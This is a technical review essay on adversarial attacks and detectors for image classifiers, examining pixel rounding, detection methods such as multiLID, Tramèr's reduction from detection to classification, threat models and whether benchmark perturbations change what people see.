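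DDN averaged 0.21 on the same CIFAR-10 network, about a third of PGD's average. Zhang and colleagues point out that with a limited set of ε values, an attack finds the best one for a given image only by luck. AttackBench's binary search avoids much of this problem by narrowing down ε separately for each image.

Researchers could apply the same idea to detection without a new attack. They could search for the smallest ε at which APGD fools the network on each image, using the ℓ2 version of APGD for comparisons with DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. They would then round all the attacked images to whole colour steps, discard those that no longer fool the network, and train the same kind of detector on each attack's remaining images. Setting each detector to flag 1% of clean images would let them compare miss rates across attacks.

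### Rounding to 8 bits

Saving an image as an ordinary 8-bit file rounds every colour value to the nearest whole step, which can undo a very small perturbation. If an attack spread an ℓ2 length of 0.10 evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, each value would change by 0.46 of a step, and rounding would undo every change. A perturbation that survives rounding has to move some values by a full step, and an ℓ2 length of 0.10 allows this for at most about 650 of the 3,072 values.

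In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) ran each attack on 100 ImageNet images, using its designers' code with the default settings. They counted how often the attack succeeded before and after they converted its output to a valid image.

| Attack | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 100% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 23% |
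| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 | 100% | 10% |

BIM, a fixed-budget attack, lost nothing because it moves values in whole steps. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner stop just past the decision boundary, so even a small disturbance can push the image back across it. The rates aren't directly comparable because the attacks were run on different networks. Carlini-Wagner also had to produce one particular wrong class, which is harder, while Lorenz and colleagues accepted any wrong class.

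Carlini and Wagner wrote in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that rounding slightly lowers the quality of an adversarial example, and that a greedy search over valid images can restore it. They reported success rates only after rounding. The 10% that Bu and colleagues found suggests that the default code did not adequately correct for rounding.

Rounding matters for the critique's comparison because Lorenz and colleagues don't mention it and report success rates of 100% for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner throughout. If DeepFool's success on the 64-pixel ImageNet network fell to 23%, as in the other experiment, its ASRD against the image-only forest would drop from 48% to about 11%. AutoAttack's 40% at 2/255 would probably fall much less, since rounding changes a value by at most a quarter of that budget. Against the feature-map forest, DeepFool would still score higher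 than AutoAttack at 2/255, with about 12% compared with 3%.

AutoAttack's smallest budget, 0.5/255, is too small for 8-bit images, whose pixel values change in steps of 1/255. If the original is an 8-bit image, no other 8-bit image is within that budget. Excluding it removes AutoAttack's best results against the feature-map forest on ImageNet. At 64 pixels, its highest ASRD there drops from 24.28% to 5.67% when only whole-step budgets are counted.

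An attack that accounts for rounding from the start can still find small perturbations. Zhang and colleagues tested three versions of their minimum-norm attack, boundary projection, on ImageNet with 100 iterations, and all three fooled the network on every image. When the attack rounded only at the end, the average ℓ2 length was 1.43. Rounding after every iteration, so that later steps could correct for it, reduced the average to 0.32, and adjusting each step in anticipation of the rounding reduced it to 0.28. DDN, which also rounds during the attack, fooled the network on every image with an average of 0.43.

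So rounding weakens the versions of DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner that don't account for it, but it doesn't make large perturbations necessary. An average of 0.28 on ImageNet is equivalent to changing about 5,100 values by one step each, or 2% of the values in a 299 × 299 image, the size this type of network usually takes. The critique's detectors haven't been tested on such images.

### Other detectors change the order

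Other detectors catch DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner as well as AutoAttack. Three of the four critics, Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper, developed one of these, multiLID, in *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*, shortly after publishing the critique. It improves on LID, an older detector that measures how an input lies among its neighbours.

LID takes the activations in one layer of the network and finds the distances d₁ to d_k from the tested image to its *k* nearest neighbours in a batch of clean images. It then computes

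LID = −1 / (average of log(dᵢ/d_k))

Two images can have the same LID even if their neighbour distances differ. If *k* is 3, neighbours at distances 1, 1 and 2 give ratios of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, while neighbours at 0.5, 2 and 2 give ratios of 0.25, 1 and 1. The logarithms add up to −1.39 in both cases, so both images have a LID of 2.16. MultiLID keeps the *k* logarithms separate. Without their minus signs, they are 0.69, 0.69 and 0 for the first image and 1.39, 0 and 0 for the second. With 20 neighbours in each of 13 layers, each image gets 260 numbers, which a random forest uses to classify it.

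The next table gives the AUCs in per cent on undefended wide residual networks.

| Attack | LID, CIFAR-100 | LID, ImageNet | MultiLID, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack at 8/255 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| DeepFool | 60.7 | 60.3 | 100.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 56.3 | 62.0 | 100.0 |

On the same perturbations and networks, LID reproduces the critique's contrast between AutoAttack and the minimum-norm attacks, but multiLID removes it. If multiLID's F1 of 100% is right, it missed no adversarial images, so all three attacks have an ASRD of zero. In a further test with APGD, shrinking the budget didn't hide the images from the random forest, which did well at every ε, but logistic regression got worse as the perturbations shrank.

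Perfect scores for six attacks on three datasets and two types of network warrant some caution, particularly with only 400 test images per attack. A replication should check whether the batch of clean images ever contains the original of the attacked image. The original would be an unusually close neighbour, and a detector in use wouldn't have access to it. Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper say they don't claim to have solved the problem, because they tested each attack separately with constant settings.

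For LID, the contrast between AutoAttack and the other attacks partly returns when the detector is tested on a different attack from the one used in training. A random forest trained on BIM images from ImageNet classified 97.9% of images correctly in the AutoAttack test, 51.5% for DeepFool and 50.6% for Carlini-Wagner. The AUC for Carlini-Wagner was still 94.3%, so the forest usually scored attacked images higher than clean ones, but its detection threshold was in the wrong place. An operator would need examples of the new attack to correct the threshold.

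*GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki, 2025) uses gradients instead of activations. For each image, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters of the network's last layer. It adds this gradient to a set of gradients from clean images and estimates the set's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe it. It flags the image if the dimension changes by an unusual amount. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 92.7% of DeepFool images and 100% of Carlini-Wagner images.

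These rates overstate GradID's performance. GradID flags anything below the 10th or above the 90th percentile of clean images, so by design it flags about 20% of clean images. More seriously, it computes the loss with the image's true label, which a detector in use doesn't have. If the detector had that label, it could just compare it with the network's prediction. The Carlini-Wagner attack in this test also had to make a wrong class beat the correct one by a margin, which makes its perturbations larger than the minimum needed to fool the network.

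All ten other detectors in the same CIFAR-10 table caught fewer DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images than PGD images. One caught 84.5% of PGD images, 80.6% of DeepFool images and 77.9% of Carlini-Wagner images, and another caught 47.1%, 15.1% and 11.4%. Razmjoo and colleagues attribute the figures to *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), but that paper is older than most of the ten detectors, so the reference must be wrong and the numbers are hard to check. Their table has no results for AutoAttack, which they tested only on photographs of house numbers.

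Small perturbations may even help some detectors. *Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier* (2022) describes a detector that compares an ordinary classifier's output with that of an adversarially trained one. A perturbation that barely moves an image across the ordinary classifier's decision boundary may leave the other classifier's prediction unchanged, and the disagreement reveals the attack. This detector did better than an earlier one on PGD, Carlini-Wagner and a third attack. It did worse on FGSM, which fooled the ordinary classifier less often and so produced less disagreement.

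### Adversarially trained networks

A budget of 8/255 is far less excessive for adversarially trained networks, which neither the critique nor the multiLID and GradID studies attacked. AutoAttack needed at most 2/255 to fool the critique's undefended CIFAR-10 network on 94% of images. Against the DDN-trained network from the previous section, it failed at 6/255 on about a quarter of the images it succeeded on at 8/255.

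Attacks that fit the perturbation to each image would therefore be less able to reduce its size. DeepFool's median ℓ∞ perturbation on the DDN-trained network was 11/255, larger than AutoAttack's budget. The difference in detectability between the two attacks could shrink or reverse on such a network.

The closest experiment is in *A Statistical Defense Approach for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2019), which tested two detectors before and after adversarial training of the classifier, using new attacks against the retrained network. Adversarial training made detection easier overall, especially for FGSM, but detection got worse for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. The paper attributes this to the retrained network's slightly lower accuracy.

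This would suggest that the contrast persists, or even grows, but the training lasted a few epochs, with FGSM images replacing half of each batch. FGSM training gives little protection against better attacks. When Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM, the average ℓ2 perturbation that DDN needed rose only from 0.21 to 0.24, whereas training with DDN's own images raised it to 0.71. So the 2019 experiment may have used a network that small perturbations could still fool easily, unlike those at the top of RobustBench.

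## Does being caught by a known detector make an attack harmless?

An attack that a detector catches is harmless only as long as attackers keep using it unchanged. Lorenz and colleagues tested this case, with an attacker who doesn't know there is a detector. Attackers who do know can look for other errors within the same perturbation budget. Detectors that did well against fixed attacks have often failed against attacks adapted to them, as Tramèr observes in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021).

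### What the attacker knows

*RAID* (2020), which proposes its own detector, calls an attacker "static" if they are unaware of the detector and "adaptive" if they know about it and may respond to it. A static attacker only has to make the classifier mislabel the image, while an adaptive attacker has the harder task of also getting the detector to accept it.

*Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes two attackers who know about the detector. One knows everything about both the classifier and the detector. The other, which the paper calls "black-box", knows how the detector works but has neither system's parameters. Lorenz and colleagues instead use "black-box" for a detector that sees only the image.

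In the critique's experiments, every attack targeted only the classifier, while each detector was trained on images made by the same attack it was tested against. An operator would have to run one detector without knowing which attack to expect.

Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows about the defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) bases this assumption on Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows how it works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, but it must be easy to replace and impossible to work out by querying the system. A detector's design doesn't meet these conditions. The paper calls a defence against an unaware attacker an "absolute bare-minimum" that gives no reason to expect success against later attacks. *Obfuscated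 Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that a defence should be tested after the defender has fully specified it, and tested again after any change.

### The critics' argument

Lorenz and colleagues write that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect, "almost entirely preventing successful attacks in practice". They also call the benchmark's setting "unrealistically strong" and warn that it might hold back practically useful methods. They seem to reason that a simple detector flags nearly all AutoAttack images, that real attackers would send images like these, and that a flagged image does no damage. The attack would then fail in practice, and a benchmark based on it would overstate the danger.

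The claim that the detector flags nearly all the images is correct for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, at least on undefended networks.

The claim that real attackers would send such images assumes that they don't know about the detector, because an attacker who knew would have a reason to send something else. It also assumes that they use AutoAttack at its full budget. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 pixels, AutoAttack's ASRD against the image-only random forest was 11.00% at 8/255 but 48.84% at 1/255. Every perturbation within 1/255 is also within 8/255, so the budget that Lorenz and colleagues call too strong includes perturbations that their own image-only detector can't distinguish from clean images, even after training on examples of them.

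Whether a flagged image does damage depends on the application. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) points out that in many safety-critical applications, giving no answer does less harm than giving a wrong one. But *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that rejects an altered speed-limit sign. The car may not know how to react, and a person may have to step in. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the service can succeed by getting images rejected.

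Even if a detector caught all of AutoAttack's images, they would still show that the classifier makes errors within the budget, so the benchmark wouldn't necessarily overstate the danger. An operator also has to plan for the attack that works best. In the critique's CIFAR-10 results, the image-only forest missed 53.33% of DeepFool's images, so AutoAttack's ASRD of zero is little evidence of how safe the whole system is.

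### Tramèr's reduction

Tramèr proved that a good detector can be turned into a good classifier, though possibly a hopelessly slow one. The proof treats the classifier and its detector as one system that either gives a label or rejects the image. Its robust accuracy with rejection at a budget ε is the share of test images that meet two conditions:

- the system accepts the clean image and classifies it correctly;
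- for every perturbed version within ε, the system either rejects it or classifies it correctly.

According to the theorem, one can convert a system with a given robust accuracy with rejection at distance ε into a classifier that never rejects anything and has at least the same robust accuracy at distance ε/2. The classifier's accuracy on clean images is also at least as high as the original system's. For example, a system that scores 90% at 8/255 yields a classifier that scores at least 90% at 4/255.

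The constructed classifier works as follows.

1. It runs the original system on the image it receives. If the system accepts the image, the classifier returns the system's label.
2. If the system rejects the image, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for an image that the system accepts, and returns the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, it guesses.

To see why this works, suppose the system is robust up to 8/255 on a clean image, and an attacker changes that image by at most 4/255. If the system accepts the changed image, its label is correct, because the change is within 8/255. If the system rejects it, the search must find an accepted image, because the system accepts the clean image, which is at most 4/255 away. The search may find a different image first, but that image is at most 4/255 from the changed image, and so at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from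 the clean one. Since the system accepts it, its label must also be correct.

Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the only valid messages for one bit are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other. But the receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearer valid message. In general, a code can correct about half as many errors as it can detect.

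The reduction also works in the other direction. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, one can build a system that rejects an image whenever any image within ε/2 of it would get a different label. This system's robust accuracy with rejection at ε is at least as high as the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. However, it also rejects clean images that lie close to a decision boundary, so its accuracy on clean images may fall as low as the classifier's robust accuracy.

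### How much the slow search matters

The search limits what the theorem proves. An 8-bit CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a budget of 4/255 allows up to nine settings for each. There can therefore be as many as 9^3,072 images to check, a number with more than 2,900 digits. For neural networks, no known shortcut is guaranteed to find an accepted image. The theorem thus leaves open whether detection is easier than classification for systems that have to run in a reasonable time.

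Tramèr argues that the result matters anyway, because robustness seems to be limited more by training data than by computing power. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but it is difficult to carry this over to new ones. The reduction needs no additional training data, only more computation when classifying an image, and Tramèr knew of no way to gain much robustness by using more computation at that stage.

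Later theory weakens this argument. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, construct a task on which extra computation after the input arrives provably helps the defence. Under cryptographic assumptions, a defence that uses it withstands attacks that would defeat any fixed model with the same training budget. The task is artificial, though. Attackers may submit any input, and a question can have several valid answers, so the result doesn't show that image classifiers would benefit. Gluch and colleagues also cite a 2022 evaluation of image defences that do extra computation on each input, none of which improved on fixed models.

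Defences with mathematical guarantees closely match the factor of two. Tramèr compares a CIFAR-10 classifier that has a guaranteed robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255 with a different system that has a guaranteed 37% at 8/255 when it is allowed to reject inputs. At twice these distances, the figures are 33% and 32%. He cautions that the reduction means less for guaranteed scores, because unlimited computation could certify any robust classifier by checking every possible image.

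### What near-perfect detection would imply

The reduction gives a quick test of whether a detection claim is plausible. Many papers report only separate error rates, so Tramèr uses a lower bound:

robust accuracy with rejection ≥ 1 − (false-alarm rate + miss rate + error rate on clean images)

One CIFAR-10 detector had a false-alarm rate of 20% and a miss rate of 19% at an ℓ2 budget of 4, and was paired with a classifier that misclassified 5% of clean images. Together they have a robust accuracy with rejection of at least 56%, and the theorem converts the pair into a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that budget.

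He applied the test to 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied a classifier much better than the best at the time, although none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. He says the main reason is that most of them had tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered every attack.

The critique's detectors can be tested in the same way. On CIFAR-10, logistic regression on feature maps had false-alarm and miss rates of 2% each for AutoAttack at 8/255, and the network misclassified 13% of clean images. If that miss rate held for every perturbation within 8/255, robust accuracy with rejection would be at least 83%, and the reduction would give a classifier with the same robust accuracy at 4/255. Tramèr puts the best result at 4/255 at about 79% for classifiers trained without additional data. The assumption therefore implies that Lorenz and colleagues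 could have beaten that result by adding a frequency transform and logistic regression to an undefended network, which AutoAttack fooled on every image at 4/255.

The 2% miss rate probably applies only to the AutoAttack images in the test. The same type of detector missed 45.67% of DeepFool's images.

MultiLID, the later detector, has an AUC of 100% for AutoAttack at 8/255, but its designers do not claim that it catches every harmful perturbation within that budget. If it did, and raised no false alarms, the reduction would give an ImageNet classifier whose robust accuracy at 4/255 equalled the network's clean accuracy. The highest AutoAttack score on ImageNet at 4/255 is 62.12%, so any ordinary network that classifies more than 62.12% of clean images correctly would set a record.

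The AUCs in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* can't be converted into a robust accuracy, because a single AUC doesn't give the false-alarm and miss rates at any one threshold. That paper does test more than the critique does. It also trains the detector on PGD images and tries it on other attacks without retraining, and it separately tests the detector against an attack that takes it into account.

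### Attackers in practice

Lorenz and colleagues have a stronger case for particular deployments, where attackers often know little and can do little. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this point about network intrusion detection systems. Outsiders have no access to the model's gradients, and operators don't design these systems to answer outsiders' queries. The paper cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others, who found no concrete evidence that a real attacker had ever used gradients to evade intrusion detection. Attackers also lack direct access to many image classifiers, although images differ from network traffic.

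*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published cases of supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from a public collection kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. In some, the attack wouldn't have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics carried out the attack without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) adds that the model is only one part of the system real attackers face.

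A detector can be useful in such settings even if an expert could defeat it. It stops people who run unmodified public attack software, and it makes attacks harder for everyone else. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) proposes a detector that monitors the queries a system receives. It reports that an attack designed for this kind of detector succeeded only by adding so much noise that the attack no longer served its purpose.

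*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* points out that real attackers don't have to keep their changes imperceptible. If no person looks at the image, an attacker may not care how noisy it is.

Carlini and colleagues accept that a test of a particular spam filter against outsiders should look very different from a worst-case test of a self-driving car's vision system. ASRD can suit a narrow test like the spam filter's, provided that the researchers say who the attacker is and what the attacker knows. RobustBench measures the worst case for a classifier without a detector. Researchers may want that figure even when they expect no attacker, for example to see how far machine vision falls short of human vision.

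### Scoring a classifier together with its detector

Robust accuracy with rejection is a better score than ASRD for a system with a detector. It should be reported with the false-alarm rate, because the detector's threshold affects both. Chen and colleagues chose thresholds that rejected 1% of correctly classified clean images on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its threshold for a false-alarm rate of 2%, and *Learning to Verify* (2026) uses 5%, including in tests against attackers who know the detector. Carlini and colleagues also recommend a ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold.

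An invented example shows how the score differs from ASRD. A classifier labels 800 of 1,000 clean images correctly, and its detector wrongly rejects 40 (5%) of those 800. Two attacks within the same budget each fool the classifier on all 800 images. The detector misses 16 images from the attack that makes large changes and 400 from the one that makes small changes.

Suppose the 16 images are among the 400, and the 400 include 20 of the images that the detector wrongly rejects when they are clean. None of the 16 is among those 20. The system accepts and correctly classifies 760 clean images, and the small changes break 380 of them.

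| Attack used | ASRD | Robust accuracy with rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Large changes | 2% | 74.4% |
| Small changes | 50% | 38.0% |
| Both | No single value | 38.0% |

Someone who tested only the large changes would report an ASRD of 2% and might conclude that the system was nearly safe. Robust accuracy with rejection would also be too high in that test, at 74.4%. But it is defined over every perturbation within the budget, so it has to fall to 38% once the tester adds the small changes. Even 38% is an upper bound, since a third attack might lower it further.

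The two measures also treat false alarms differently. A detector that rejects every image gets an ASRD of zero, which is a perfect score. Its robust accuracy with rejection is also zero, the worst possible score on that measure, because the system accepts no clean images.

Robust accuracy with rejection has its own weakness, because it counts any rejection of a perturbed image as a success, even if the change is tiny and the classifier should have coped with it. In an extreme case that Chen and colleagues found on MNIST, a published defence had 75.50% robust accuracy with rejection at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and rejected only 1.82% of clean images. Yet for 99.30% of test images, it rejected at least one version changed by no more than 0.02 per pixel.

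A stricter proposed score allows rejection only for larger perturbations. The tester chooses a fraction α of the perturbation budget, and the system must accept and correctly classify every perturbed image up to that size. It may reject images with larger perturbations. Setting α to 0 gives robust accuracy with rejection, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary robust accuracy. Operators can use a plot of the score for all values of α to choose the value that reflects how harmful a rejection is to them.

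Chen and colleagues also built a practical version of the system in Tramèr's reverse construction. It takes an adversarially trained classifier and rejects an image if a short PGD search finds a change of up to about 1.4/255 that alters the prediction. They tested it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a set of attacks that accounted for the rejection rule, and counted an image as broken if any attack succeeded. Robust accuracy with rejection was about 57%, compared with 50% for an adversarially trained classifier that rejected images when its confidence was low. Both figures are far below the 83% that the critique's detector would reach if its results for AutoAttack held for every perturbation within the same budget.

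## Do the perturbations change what the image shows?

On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack at 8/255 can change an image so much that people no longer recognise it, at least when it targets a strong adversarially trained network. In the main study of this problem, about 7% of the test images no longer clearly showed their original class. Perturbations made against undefended networks, like those in the critique, seem to have little effect on what people see.

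### Three meanings of "too strong"

A perturbation can be too strong because a detector can find it, because a person can see it, or because the image no longer shows its original class. A detector, or a person who looks closely, may notice faint coloured grain over a photograph of a horse, but the photograph still shows a horse, and a classifier that answers "dog" is wrong. If the perturbation makes the horse look like a dog to people, "dog" is a reasonable answer and the benchmark's label is wrong.

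Lorenz and colleagues write that AutoAttack, even at smaller budgets, appears to modify images "beyond reasonable class boundaries", which sounds like a claim about what the images show. But they measured only attack success and whether a detector could find the perturbation, and they offer no data from human viewers. They may have meant the classifier's own boundaries, since APGD does push images far past the point where an undefended network's prediction changes. Crossing those boundaries doesn't make an image's original label wrong.

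### Can people see the perturbation?

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), Redgrave and Czajka asked 330 people to pick out perturbed photographs of birds. Each person saw ten photographs in five versions, one clean and four attacked with ℓ∞ budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants almost always missed the smallest perturbations. They noticed most of those at 4/255 and more than 80% of those at 8/255. People who weren't looking for perturbations would probably notice fewer, because the participants had seen examples beforehand and could compare several versions of the same photograph.

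Redgrave and Czajka conclude that perturbations of 8/255 may be too obvious to count as successful attacks, and that small budgets deserve more attention. Their AutoAttack results support this for undefended networks. At 1/255, the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-50 on the birds fell from 73.72% to 0.15%. The accuracy of a conventionally adversarially trained ResNet-50 fell from 34.63% to 27.79% at 1/255 and to 4.59% at 8/255, and more than half of the total drop came above 2/255. Most of the robust network's loss of accuracy therefore required perturbations that people had a fair chance of seeing. But visible noise doesn't change which bird an image shows, so these results don't put the labels in doubt.

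### Can people still recognise the image?

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the WideResNet-94-16 that leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. GPT-4 and three members of the research group assigned each of these attacked images to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then did the same for the clean versions.

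GPT-4 got 44% of the attacked images right. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score 90.46% on the whole test set, assuming they would get all the other 7,371 images right. This implies that the three people averaged about 64% on the 2,629 images.

Part of the missing 10% consists of images that people also misclassify without the attack, although Bartoldson and colleagues attribute it to images that no longer fit their labels. People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions. They got about 11% or 15% of the clean versions wrong too, depending on whether the 25% means percentage points or a relative drop. The attack would then account for roughly 560 to 660 of the 954 human errors, or 6% to 7% of the test set. Some of the images were difficult from the start, since the 2,629 include 632 that the network misclassifies even without an attack.

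Bartoldson and colleagues' own count of unrecognisable images is close to this. They called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters chose its original class, or if one rater chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class. They call these images "deceptive". The others were "ambiguous", with no clear object of the original class.

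Three people from one group are a small sample, and other raters might judge the images differently. But all three did at least 21% worse on the attacked images than on the clean ones, so the effect doesn't depend on one careless rater.

### What this means for the highest possible score

Suppose a test image shows a horse, and an image within 8/255 of it looks like a dog to people. A classifier that labels both images as people do isn't robust on the horse image, by the benchmark's definition. If the 727 judgements are correct, a classifier that always labelled images as people do would have a true robust accuracy of at most 92.7%.

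The real limit may be lower, because AutoAttack searched for images that fool the network, not people, and the raters never saw the 7,371 attacked images that the network classified correctly. A measured score could still exceed the limit, because AutoAttack might not find the same invalid images when it attacks another model. That model might also give the original label to images in which people can no longer see that class, which the benchmark would count as correct.

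Bartoldson and colleagues propose that the benchmark exclude images that AutoAttack can make invalid. The table shows how this affects the scores, in per cent.

| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71 | 79.49 |
| People (estimate) | 90.46 | 96.46 |

Removing the invalid images was bound to raise the estimate of human accuracy, because the same raters' mistakes determined which images to remove. The network's score is more informative. The network still gets about one in five of the remaining images wrong. People could recognise 1,902 of the 2,629 images it failed on, so invalid labels explain only about 28% of its failures.

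The researchers also predicted a ceiling from the results of over 200 training runs. For synthetic training images of perfect quality, they fitted the loss under attack as

L = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

where N is the number of parameters in the network and D the number of training images. As both grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and leave E, which they estimate at 0.48. They convert losses to accuracies with a straight line, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L, which gives a ceiling of 89.8%.

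This is very close to the 90.46% estimated for people, but the match is partly luck. Another formula they fitted has E = 0.52, and the same conversion gives 86.8%. Both figures are long extrapolations, since their best network reached only about 74%. They estimate that reaching human performance by scale alone would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 current processors, so the ceiling does not limit today's models.

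### Why the attacked model matters

Perturbations of the same size can affect people very differently depending on which network the attack targeted. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people photographs for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. The perturbations came from attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on three adversarially trained versions.

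At an ℓ2 budget of 30, perturbations made against one of the robust networks led people to give a wrong category about 90% of the time. Random noise and perturbations made against the ordinary network had very little effect at the same budget. When the attacks aimed for a particular category, people picked it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changing the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often the perturbations misled people.

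A likely reason is that an ordinary network relies partly on faint patterns that people ignore, so an attack can change its answer by altering only those patterns. Adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to them, so the attack has to change something more substantial. In the images that fooled their network, Bartoldson and colleagues saw altered edges, textures and colours, which people also use to recognise objects. They also cite a 2023 study by Subramanian and others, which found that people rely on a narrower range of spatial frequencies within the range that networks use.

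*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, a 2018 paper, found that attacks on ordinary networks also raised people's error rate when they saw the images only briefly. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, this effect generally disappears when people have enough time. Extra time may not help people classify the invalid CIFAR-10 images.

An ℓ2 budget of 30, spread evenly over a 224-pixel image, moves every colour value by about 20 steps, while RobustBench's ImageNet budget allows 4. Gaziv and colleagues note that attack studies typically use ℓ2 budgets of 3 or less, and that two natural images are usually about 130 apart. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that ImageNet labels become wrong at the benchmark's budget, and Bartoldson and colleagues leave that question open.

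In a 224×224 image, a perturbation of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 12.2, well within the range where attacks on the ordinary network hardly affected people. This counts against reading the critics' remark as a claim about human vision. The comparison is indirect, because the critique used smaller images.

There is some evidence on CIFAR-100 that perturbations can change what an image shows. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) defends a model that combines predictions from several resolutions and network layers. It replies to an earlier evaluation that found almost no robustness but used perturbations well over the 8/255 limit. With attacks inside the limit, the note reports a preliminary robust accuracy above 20%. It also reports that attacks that fooled the model "not infrequently" changed what people saw in a similar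 way, and shows a house that becomes a road and a sea that becomes a mountain. The model's defenders chose these examples, so they don't show how common such changes are.

### What the question to viewers measures

How much people seem to agree with a fooled network depends on how the question is worded. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018) reports eight experiments in which people could identify the label a machine had given an image, even for patterns that others had described as unrecognisable. But people can guess that a machine would label a pattern as a bird without seeing a bird in it themselves.

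*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) describes a study that asked people whether a network's label for an attacked ImageNet photograph was relevant to it. They accepted 22.01% of these labels, often because they could easily find the named object in the photograph. An ImageNet photograph can show several objects but has only one official label, so in such cases the official label was incomplete before the attack. This should matter less on CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are mostly easy to tell apart.

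### Do robust networks see what people see?

Robust networks respond to some of the same changes as people, but they often classify images differently. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, 2026) used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures that two robust ImageNet networks classified differently. Sixty people then chose between the networks' two answers, with ten judging each picture.

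Each of the four networks agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The average had to be 50%, because each person's choice matched one network and not the other. One network could have matched people much better than the others, but none did. A person's choice matched the majority choice of the other participants about 86% of the time.

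A fairer comparison uses 17 other RobustBench models that were not involved in creating the pictures. Their answers matched those of individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between a model's robustness and its agreement with people. These results mean that when a robust network changes its answer, that is poor evidence that people would now see a different class. They don't contradict the models' robustness scores, because the pictures weren't small perturbations of photographs.

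The opposite mistake is also possible. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) makes large, visible changes to an image without changing the network's answer. On CIFAR-10, the attacked network still got every image right, while a separate recogniser, standing in for human viewers, got about 49% right. A pilot with five people also found a gap. Adversarial training didn't reduce the attack's success. Keeping the same answer under heavy distortion therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a network recognises the object as a person would.

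### Attacks that keep the label correct

Bartoldson and colleagues want attacks that produce only valid images, ones that still contain the information needed to assign the original label. Every failure would then be a real mistake, and a classifier that matched human vision could score 100%. Restricting attacks this way might also help during training. They show an image of a horse that could be either a horse or a dog after a ten-step PGD attack, the kind used in adversarial training. Training on such an image with the label "horse" teaches the network to give an answer that people might reject.

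A norm limit can't guarantee that an image stays valid, because it restricts how much the colour values change, not what the image shows. The tester could lower ε, but a limit small enough to keep the most fragile image valid would also exclude larger changes that leave other images recognisable. Removing invalid images afterwards, as Bartoldson and colleagues did, takes human labour, and an attack on a different model may produce different invalid images.

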